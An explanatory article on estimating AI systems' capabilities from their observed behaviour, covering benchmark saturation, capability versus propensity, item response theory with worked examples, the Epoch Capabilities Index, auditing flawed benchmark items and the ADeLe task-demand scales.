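# Estimating an AI system's capabilities from its observed behaviour

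## What is being estimated, and what an observer can see

Capability estimation means judging what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do from its observable behaviour, such as the answers it gives, the moves it makes in a game, or the code or text it produces. Companies do this before they release a system, regulators do it to decide which systems need stronger safeguards, and buyers do it to choose between products. Some AI systems also do it, for example when one program selects another for a job or grades its output. The usual method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which usually produces a percentage.

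Suppose that two language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, each answer the same 50 easy questions correctly. An observer cannot tell from these scores which model will do better on hard questions. The scores do give evidence about how well each model answers easy questions like these. A model with a true success rate of 94% would get all 50 right less than one time in twenty, so a model with a much lower rate would be unlikely to produce this result.

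This situation is common. A test is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a recent count that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. The paper recreates the two-system problem from historical data. Each estimation method was given only correct solutions, to questions that the three strongest earlier systems had all solved, and had to predict how capable newer systems would prove on the remaining, harder questions. The newer systems were the target models, and the earlier ones, whose capability was known, served as reference models.

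### Capability, performance and propensity

A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, while performance is what it actually did on given tasks under given conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition that connects the two, under which a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes luck, since a program that prints random numbers will sometimes print a correct sum even though it can't add. The quotation marks around "tried" leave open whether software can try to do anything. The definition includes this condition so that failures with another cause, such as a refusal, don't count as a lack of capability.

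So a single test result does not prove that a system has or lacks a capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, a language model not yet trained to follow instructions. Such a model may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format and still assign the higher probability to the right completion. A system can also pass a test without having the capability, if it saw the questions during training and repeats the answers.

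*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that evaluations should assess the whole configuration, including prompts, tools and workflow, and supports this with two trials in medical diagnosis. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored only 2 percentage points above doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors with conventional resources. A follow-up trial kept the cases and the scoring but changed the procedure. Doctor and model assessed each case independently, and the model then combined the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. An estimate based on the doctors in the first trial would have greatly underestimated what the same model could contribute.

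A propensity is what a system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) separates it from capability by its effect on success. More capability never lowers the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can. One of the paper's test questions offers a choice of $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, though either may be able to do the arithmetic.

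The researchers pushed the tendencies of six families of language models in one direction or the other and found that capability and propensity together predicted success better than either alone. They deliberately made the questions easy so that ability would not decide the outcome, and they note that on ordinary benchmarks other factors often outweigh the effect of propensity. Propensities matter more directly for safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that evaluators need to know both a system's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them, because the likelihood of harm depends on both.

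### Four things an estimate can aim at

The person with the two perfect scores needs to know only which system is better, but even a ranking rests on assumptions. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, starts from the relation "is at least as capable as" and asks when numbers can represent it. One requirement is transitivity, meaning that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. This can fail when systems are compared across several fields. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C in coding, B, C, A in mathematics, and C, A, B in law. Then A beats B in two fields out of three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. No single number per system can reproduce that pattern, so a leaderboard that gives each system one score reflects a choice about how to weigh the fields.

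A level on a scale is a stronger claim than a ranking because it shows how far a system is from others, or whether it is above or below a threshold. A regulator needs a level to decide whether a system has crossed a danger threshold.

Someone about to delegate a job to an AI system needs to know how likely the system is to succeed at it. The system's overall capability level helps estimate this only when combined with some measure of the job's difficulty, and a system with a higher overall level can still be less likely to succeed at a given task.

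The remaining aim is to estimate a ceiling, the most a system could do. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a hypothetical model to show how a ceiling differs from an average. The model attempts ten tasks four times each. If it solves nine of them every time and the tenth never, its pass rate is 90%. Its floor (the share of tasks it solves on every attempt) and its ceiling (the share it solves at least once) are also 90%. If it instead solves each of those nine tasks on only some attempts, the ceiling stays at 90% but the floor falls to zero.

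This kind of ceiling depends on the number of attempts. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) counts a task towards the "capability ceiling" if a system solves it at least once in three runs. A task with a 5% chance of success per run would count about one time in seven, but almost always if the system had 100 runs. To try to exclude lucky guesses, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a task feasible only when the probability of success exceeds zero by a set margin, though someone still has to choose the margin. More attempts, better prompts or better tools may always reveal more, so the *Singapore Consensus* treats the worst behaviour found in a safety assessment as typically only a lower bound on the worst possible.

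### What the observer has to go on

Black-box access means that an observer can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but not its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal states. Authors draw the border in different places. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count a system's visible reasoning as black-box material and output probabilities as "grey-box", an intermediate category. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts both in the intermediate category, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) places server logs and records of tool use there. Two evaluators who both report black-box testing may therefore have had quite different evidence in front of them. In the broad sense, which suits the question of what outputs can reveal, an observer may have:

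- Final answers, which an answer key or a checking program turns into passes and failures.
- Transcripts, the full records of how a system worked on a task, including visible reasoning, messages and tool use. These can differ between systems whose scores are identical.
- Output probabilities, where the provider returns them. If a system gives the right answer a probability of 60%, one number is enough to see it. An observer who can only draw sample answers needs about 100 of them to pin the figure down to a standard error of five percentage points.
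- Costs, such as time, money and the amount of text generated. Response time is a poor guide to ability because, as Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, hardware and network delays often dominate it. The length of a system's reasoning may be more informative.
- Histories: earlier results of the same system, of its predecessors, or of other systems on the same tasks.

How the observer accesses the system can distort all of these. Charnock and colleagues warn that a commercial service's safeguards can obscure what the underlying model could do, and that query limits can leave an evaluator with too few samples for a statistically firm result.

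The observer can be a correctness model, a judge model, another agent in the same environment, or a person with a statistical model. A correctness model learns from past passes and failures to predict how likely an answer is to be right. A judge model is an AI system that reads and assesses another system's output. An agent in the same environment has an advantage if it can choose what the observed system must attempt.

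*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a program that works this way. In its example, the program has to learn when a robot vehicle can move. It holds three hypotheses: the vehicle needs a charged battery, it needs an uncharged one, or the charge makes no difference. The program first has the vehicle attempt a move with a charged battery. The vehicle succeeds, which eliminates the second hypothesis. The program then has it attempt the same move with an uncharged battery. The vehicle fails, which eliminates the third.

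An observer who had only a log of successful trips on a full battery could never have taken that last step, however long the log was. An evaluator who has only a system's answers to fifty easy questions is in much the same position.

### Two theories of capability

To estimate a capability from any of this evidence, evaluators need some view of what a capability is. They mainly use two views, both borrowed from the testing of people, and often adopt one without saying so.

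The older view, classical test theory, treats a score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. Capability is then expected accuracy on a defined set of tasks, and the natural estimate is the share of right answers. Nearly all published benchmark results take this form. Jo and Wilson point out that averaging implicitly assumes every question is equally informative about capability. The average alone also does not justify extending a result to other kinds of questions.

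That is a serious limitation, because few people care about the benchmark itself. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and care about a mathematics benchmark only as a sign of this. The alternative view treats capability as a hidden trait, called ability, that generates the answers. Item response theory, the main family of models of this type, estimates systems' abilities and questions' difficulties together on one scale.

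The two views can give different estimates from the same answers. For example, two systems might answer four equally difficult questions. Two of the questions discriminate sharply, meaning that slightly stronger systems usually pass them and slightly weaker ones usually fail. The other two discriminate poorly. System A passes the sharp pair and fails the poor pair, and system B does the opposite. Both have an estimated expected accuracy of 50%, but a common hidden-trait model gives more weight to the sharp questions. With discrimination values of 2 and 0.5, and all four difficulties set at zero, it places A at about +0.86 and B at about −0.86.

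Difficulty can have a similar effect across different sets of questions. Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available language models on eight tasks. They found that one model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because the questions were easier. The rankings of the models generally agreed under both theories, so the choice of theory seems to matter less for ranking models than for estimating their level of ability.

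Jo and Wilson also object that both theories treat whatever they cannot explain as random noise. But an AI system's behaviour shifts systematically with the wording of a question, the settings used to generate answers and the preceding conversation. A benchmark normally has one wording per question, and the same few people often wrote all of them, so the shifts may not cancel out no matter how many questions it has.

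Another difficulty is that nobody can inspect the hidden trait to see what it is. Kearns fitted standard factor models, which look for a few hidden traits behind many scores, to results from a public leaderboard. The dominant trait appeared to be a stand-in for the size of the AI models. A revised model that separated size from capability predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an established method based on size trends.

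*One Capability or Many?* (2026) used scores on twelve benchmarks to examine whether economic benchmarks measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. A test of how the scores correlate with one another and a test of how well they predict held-out scores led to opposite conclusions. For forecasting, the predictive test is surely the better guide.

When two systems both get perfect scores, neither theory lets an observer tell which is more capable. The estimated expected accuracy is 100% for both. Under a hidden-trait model, a higher assumed ability fits a perfect record better, so the best-fitting estimate for both systems is infinite unless a prior assumption limits it.

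### How to score an estimate

An observer can check the estimate against results on harder tasks once they are available. Observers mostly use four measures to do this, and each scores a different quality of the estimate.

Squared error is the square of the gap between the estimated and the true value, usually averaged over systems. Suppose two systems have true abilities of 1 and 3. Estimates of 1.5 and 2.5 give a mean squared error of 0.25, while a baseline estimate of 2 for both gives 1, which is four times higher. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, the best method had a mean squared error of 0.26, 5.27 times lower than the baseline's.

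How impressive such a ratio is depends on the baseline. This one assigned every target model the average capability of the reference models, which all came from the preceding half-year. When newer systems are generally stronger, that estimate tends to be too low, so a method can beat it partly by detecting the general improvement.

Correlation measures whether estimates and true values rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. A high correlation supports a ranking of systems but doesn't show that the estimates are close to the true values. If three systems truly score 50, 60 and 70 and the estimates are 10, 20 and 90, the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order, is a perfect 1, although every estimate is off by at least 20 points. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the values themselves, is still 0.92. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) computed Spearman correlations between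 the size of language models and the models' ratings of themselves, and found a strong negative correlation between size and reported effort on the same tasks.

To measure calibration error, the observer groups predictions by stated probability and compares that probability with the fraction of answers in each group that were right. Suppose a predictor gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right and seven are right, a gap of 20 percentage points. It gives ten more a 60% chance and six are right, a gap of zero. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 10 points. A predictor with low calibration error can still be useless. If 65% of all answers are right, a predictor that always outputs 65% is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

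The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) detects that fault. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The predictor that always outputs 65% ties every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but could ruin the calibration, so someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs measures of both.

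## Turning scored answers into an ability estimate

Percentages are hard to compare when systems have taken different tests. If system A answers 90% of an easy test correctly and system B answers 70% of a hard one, B may well be the stronger system even though A scored higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that evaluators often lack results for two models on the same benchmark. Averaging the available scores doesn't solve this, because a developer can raise a system's average by leaving out the hard tests.

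Item response theory (IRT) corrects for this by estimating how hard each item is, an item being a single question or task. The standard formula gives the chance that a system passes an item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50% for any discrimination. With a = 1, a system one unit above an item's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a system three units above it passes 95% of the time. For the system one unit above, the chance is 88% with a = 2 and 62% with a = 0.5.

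Knowing the item difficulties lets us compare A and B. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, the easy items have a difficulty of −2 and the hard ones have a difficulty of 1. Solving the formula for ability gives θ = b + ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. A's ability is then about 0.2 and B's is about 1.85, so B is well ahead.

### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

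Item difficulties are usually not known in advance, and the share of systems that fail an item is a poor measure of its difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that a difficulty estimate should also account for how capable those systems are, since an item that only weak systems attempted will look harder than it is. IRT programs therefore estimate abilities and difficulties together, from a table with a row for each system and a column for each item.

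Two systems that took different tests can be compared through a third system that took both. Suppose that system D took only test 1 and scored 60%, system E took only test 2 and scored 60%, and system F scored 80% on test 1 and 50% on test 2. If all items within a test are equally difficult and every item has a discrimination of 1, F's ability is 1.39 units above the difficulty of test 1 and equal to the difficulty of test 2. Test 2 is therefore 1.39 units harder than test 1, and because D and E got the same score, E is 1.39 units more able than D.

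In real data, chance makes such links inconsistent, so a program searches for the values that best fit all the results. For any proposed set of abilities, difficulties and discriminations, the formula gives the probability of each recorded pass or failure. The product of these probabilities is called the likelihood, and the program adjusts the values to make it as large as possible. One way is to hold the difficulties fixed while adjusting the abilities, then do the reverse, and repeat until the values stop changing. Only recorded answers enter the product, so the method doesn't need scores for items that a system skipped.

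The data do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. Evaluators must fix both by convention, for example by giving the systems a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.3 can therefore be interpreted only relative to the other systems and items on the scale. If two groups of systems took completely separate items, an evaluator could shift one group and its items up or down the scale without worsening the fit, and so could not tell from the results which group was stronger.

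### A worked example with five items

Suppose five items have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, already estimated using reference models, and each has a discrimination of 1. The target model passes the three easiest items and fails the other two.

If its ability were 0, the probability of exactly this pattern would be 0.21. At an ability of 2 it would be 0.11. The probability peaks at 0.24 when ability is about 0.59, and that is the estimate. At this point the expected number of passes equals the actual number, three:

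| Item difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing at θ = 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Information | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

The bottom row gives each item's information, which measures how much an answer to it narrows down the estimate. It equals a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing. The standard error, one divided by the square root of the total information, is about 1.1. A rough 95% interval therefore runs from −1.6 to 2.7. This covers most of the items' difficulty range and extends past the hardest item, so the system's level is still very uncertain after five answers.

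Because all five items discriminate equally, only the number of passes affects the estimate. A system that failed the two easiest items and passed the three hardest would also get 0.59, although that pattern is about 400 times less likely under the formula. An evaluator who saw this pattern would have reason to suspect a faulty item or some cause of failure other than lack of ability.

Now suppose the target model passes all five items. The probability of this result is 0.30 at an ability of 2, 0.82 at 4 and 0.97 at 6, and it keeps rising as ability increases. As with the fifty easy questions, no finite ability fits best, which makes this a small example of saturation.

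An evaluator can get a finite estimate by adding a prior, which is an assumption about which abilities are plausible, made before seeing any answers. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability after five passes is about 1.4. Doubling the standard deviation raises it to about 2.6 for the same answers.

### Informative items and adaptive tests

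An item is most informative when the system has an even chance of passing it. With a discrimination of 1, such an item has an information of 0.25, compared with 0.045 for an item that is three units too easy. To reduce the standard error to 0.3, an evaluator would need about 45 items of the right difficulty, or about 250 that are three units too easy. If the well-matched items had a discrimination of 2, 12 would be enough.

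An adaptive test begins with an item of medium difficulty, re-estimates the system's ability after each answer and then selects the most informative item at the current estimate. It stops when the standard error is small enough. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted IRT models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the full benchmark score, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%.

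Adaptive testing needs good estimates of the item parameters beforehand. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) warns that poor estimates harm both the selection of items and the final ability estimate. Adaptive testing also needs items suited to the system's ability. If the system can pass every item in the pool, even the best choice provides little information, so adaptive selection can't fix a saturated benchmark.

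### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the same mathematics to whole benchmarks in place of single items. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single general capability score for each model. Epoch AI uses this equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which serves as the discrimination parameter. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

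Ho and colleagues, who developed the approach, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, so every remaining model connected at least four. These overlaps make it possible to compare models that no single benchmark could compare. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would score zero on the very difficult FrontierMath benchmark, while OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would both do so well on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, that their scores would hardly differ. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty link these two, which puts all three models on one scale.

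Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

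The scale needs two fixed points. Ho and colleagues originally gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point increase should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but cautions that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI points.

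Epoch now estimates the index with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of one best value. It publishes the average of a model's capability range as the model's score, along with a 90% interval. To be included in the index, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%.

Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The change made Epoch's published intervals quite different. An Epoch AI table from before the change put Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, at 161.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.2. A later table put it at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. New benchmark results may account for some of the difference.

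In the later table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6, but both have intervals several points wide, so the half-point difference is weak evidence that one is more capable. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, because each interval gives a model's position relative to the two fixed models, and two models can share errors in those positions. With a Bayesian fit, an analyst can directly calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another.

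The highest score reported by mid-November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In an October issue of the same newsletter, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a score of 166 for both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were then tied for first place.

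A steep benchmark quickly stops distinguishing between models as their ability rises. With the slopes above, a model at 166 should score about 99% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 nearly 100%. On WeirdML their expected scores are 84% and 91%, so the gap between them is still visible.

Ho and colleagues' fit, which gives each model one number, explained 71% of the variation between models on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They had fitted the numbers to these same scores, so predictions of new ones may be less accurate. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most results lie on the flat bottom part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

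Flaws in the benchmark data can also make the index less accurate. Developers may publish only their most flattering results, a risk Epoch reduces by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make it look more capable than it is. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate the gap between open and proprietary models.

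### How well IRT copes with missing and scarce data

The best case for IRT comes from simulations, where the true abilities are known. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) gave each system a true ability and each item a true difficulty and discrimination, then generated passes and failures from the IRT formula. Kang withheld some results, to imitate evaluations in which not every system takes every test, and ranked the systems by simple average and by IRT.

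Simple averages and item response theory (IRT) both recovered the models' true order perfectly in a scenario modelled on GLUE, a language benchmark, where all 12 models took all eight tasks. Simple averages did worse when data were missing and the items differed widely in difficulty. In a scenario with ten drugs and six hospitals, one mediocre drug went only to hospitals with mild cases. It ranked ninth by true effectiveness but sixth by average success rate. Averages distorted the ranking most in a scenario with eight computer-security products and six kinds of attack, where a third of the results were missing. The rank correlation between the average scores and the true order fell to 0.81, while IRT recovered the order perfectly. Across 150 combinations of missing data and difficulty range, IRT's average rank correlation with the true order never fell below 0.993.

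Real evaluations are unlikely to go this well. Kang generated the data with the same formula that the IRT method fitted, so the method's assumptions were correct by design. Each recorded pair of system and item also had between 200 and 1,000 trials, whereas many AI benchmarks record only one answer per question. IRT can allow for missing results when a system has taken only hard tests, but it may still give a biased estimate if a developer withholds disappointing scores.

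*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic simulations and reached a less encouraging result. Statisticians developed the standard tools for human testing, which usually involves many people and a modest number of questions. AI benchmarks have few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve. The study took item characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and compared four estimation methods under three IRT models in 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster methods could produce unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

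*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports from that work that a panel of 30 test takers was too small to recover item characteristics well. It also adopts a check that Jiang and colleagues recommend. An evaluator fits the model to the real data, generates artificial results from the fitted values, and fits the model again to those results. If the second fit doesn't reproduce the values from the first, there is little reason to trust the first.

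Small panels of models cause problems for much the same reason as perfect scores. *Latency-Response Theory Model* describes two cases. If nearly every model fails an item, its estimated difficulty tends towards infinity. If every model of above-average ability passes an item and every model below average fails it, the item seems to separate the two groups perfectly, and its estimated discrimination can grow without limit. With hundreds of models, a few unexpected passes and failures would normally limit both estimates.

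*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives a real example with 15 models. Fitting a single discrimination for all items worked and preserved the ranking of the models. Fitting a separate discrimination for each item did not work, even after two million evaluations of the function being optimised. The estimated abilities ran from about −16 to 11 and the difficulties from about −32 to 25, yet the resulting ranking still had a correlation of 0.986 with the original one. A plausible ranking therefore does not prove that the estimates behind it are sound. The paper cites a traditional guideline of at least 200 test takers for a statistical model with separate discriminations.

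Few AI evaluations can meet that guideline, but a well-chosen panel of models helps. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* estimated item difficulties on non-agentic benchmarks using 12 language models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. It also added models from the top and bottom of a public leaderboard. A wide spread makes it less likely that every model passes or every model fails an item. Twelve models are still not equivalent to 200, and closely related models add even less information than their number suggests because they tend to fail the same items.

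Output probabilities can provide extra information without the need to test more models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines passes and failures with the probability a model assigns to each answer option, where available. If two models choose the right option, one with a probability of 55% and the other with 99%, both receive the same pass. The probabilities may distinguish them, although a more confident model is not always more capable.

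### Flawed items

An item with a wrong answer key counts against the systems that get it right. IRT can help find such items because stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to check 20,986 items from seven benchmarks with the answers of 114 models. They left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar.

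Their version of the formula has two extra parameters for each item. One is a floor, for correct guesses on multiple-choice questions, and the other is a ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the answer key. They fitted each item with a ceiling of 100% and again with a ceiling of zero, and flagged the item if the zero ceiling explained the answers better.

Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key, not counting items without a clear answer. The method flagged 874 items in total, of which 81% had a wrong key or no clear answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, supplied these verdicts by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so the percentages measure agreement with AI judges, not human experts. A much simpler method, based on how often the ten best models disagree with the key, achieved 91.5% on the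 top 200. Most of the signal seems to come from strong models disagreeing with the key, and IRT makes it more accurate.

Land and Bikel also read through flagged items by hand, and found three common causes:

- Automatic rules had marked an answer as correct for satisfying the way the benchmark was built, even though the alternative was better. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the supposedly better answer stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.
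- Benchmarks had copied errors from older datasets, sometimes into many variants of the same question.
- Some items had no single best answer, for example because two options were the same.

Mantell and Stewart also report mixed results from Epoch's own reviews. In one round, Epoch reached a verdict on four benchmarks, judging one sound and three flawed.

Errors in the answer key distort capability estimates most when scores are near 100%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, moving from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.2 points of capability, but moving from 98% to 99% corresponds to more than 3. If 3% of the items have wrong keys, a flawless system would score 97%. The plain formula would then put it about 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however much more capable it really was. An evaluator who did not know about the errors would mistake this ceiling for the system's actual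 capability.

### One ability or several

A single number can also hide differences between kinds of ability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an overall ECI of 164. On software benchmarks alone the order is reversed, with 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable 5.1, while Astra's score of 170 in mathematics was a record. A buyer who wanted a programming assistant and looked only at the general index would have picked the weaker of the two. (Fable 5.1 has 164 here and 166 in the October newsletter. Epoch refits the index to all the data whenever new results arrive, so scores can shift.)

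Ho and colleagues had already seen such patterns in the errors of their fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted, and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things. They kept a single capability number for each model mainly for simplicity, as a first test of whether the approach worked.

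IRT can allow for several abilities by giving each system more than one θ and each item a separate weight for each θ. In the common "compensatory" form, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice, where skill with voices can help when the picture is poor. Other tasks need both abilities. If a system passes one step of a two-step job 50% of the time and the other 95% of the time, it completes the job less than half the time, and getting better at the stronger step can barely help.

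*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes a test of whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. The test compares two versions of IRT, one that gives each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks and one that gives it a separate ability for each. If the second version fits clearly better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. The comparison has to penalise the extra abilities or use answers held out from fitting, because the second version is more flexible and will almost always match the data it was fitted to at least as well as the first.

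The results of such tests depend partly on which models take part. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* notes that tests correlate when their items vary enough in difficulty to produce large differences among test-takers. A group ranging from tiny models to the largest will show a strong common ability, since the largest models do better at nearly everything. That would fit Kearns's finding that the dominant trait in leaderboard data looked like a proxy for model size. General ability varies much less among a handful of leading models, so their ranking can depend on their relative strengths in mathematics and programming.

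Whether a single scale fits also depends on the kind of test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained most of the variation between models on their eight safety benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strict refusal is closer to a propensity than to a capability, so there was little reason to expect it to vary with truthfulness. Land and Bikel's benchmarks departed only modestly from a single scale. Reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers, were better at judging which answer people prefer than at factual questions, but the deviations were typically between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations of the models' abilities.

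On this evidence, a single number works well for comparing models that are far apart, but poorly for choosing between close rivals for a particular kind of work. Separate scores would be more useful for that choice, and a profile of abilities can also help predict success on new tasks, but each score is then based on fewer results. Epoch calculates a domain score only if a model has results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain. Some models with a general index don't meet that condition. As systems improve and benchmarks saturate, the strongest models are the most likely to have too few usable results.

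## Predicting success on tasks not yet tried

Item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from the results of systems that have already attempted it. A new task has no such results, so the theory can't give a system's chance of passing it. Anyone who wants to delegate an unfamiliar job needs another way to judge how hard it is.

One way to predict success on a new task is to rate how much of each ability the task demands, rate the system on the same scales and compare the two. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The evaluator can tell that the system will probably fail because the task demands more of the second ability than the system has. This example comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a large-scale version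 of the method.

### ADeLe: rating the tasks

ADeLe has 18 demand scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The other two cover features that make a task harder without requiring more skill. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books, tests or websites, where a system could have memorised it. "Volume" reflects how long a competent person would need. For example, ten simple sums in one question are harder to get entirely right than one. A nineteenth number, "unguessability", is the chance that a blind guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

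Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand). For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer a question at each level as at the level below, so about one person in 100 could answer at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers applied the same rule to the other scales so that a 4 in logic and a 4 in chemistry would be comparably demanding. A single question can rate high on one scale and zero on another. In a classic psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. That question may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

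The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which required 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so rating everything by hand would have taken at least 2,900 hours. For each rating, GPT-4o received the item and a rubric with three example tasks per level, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5.

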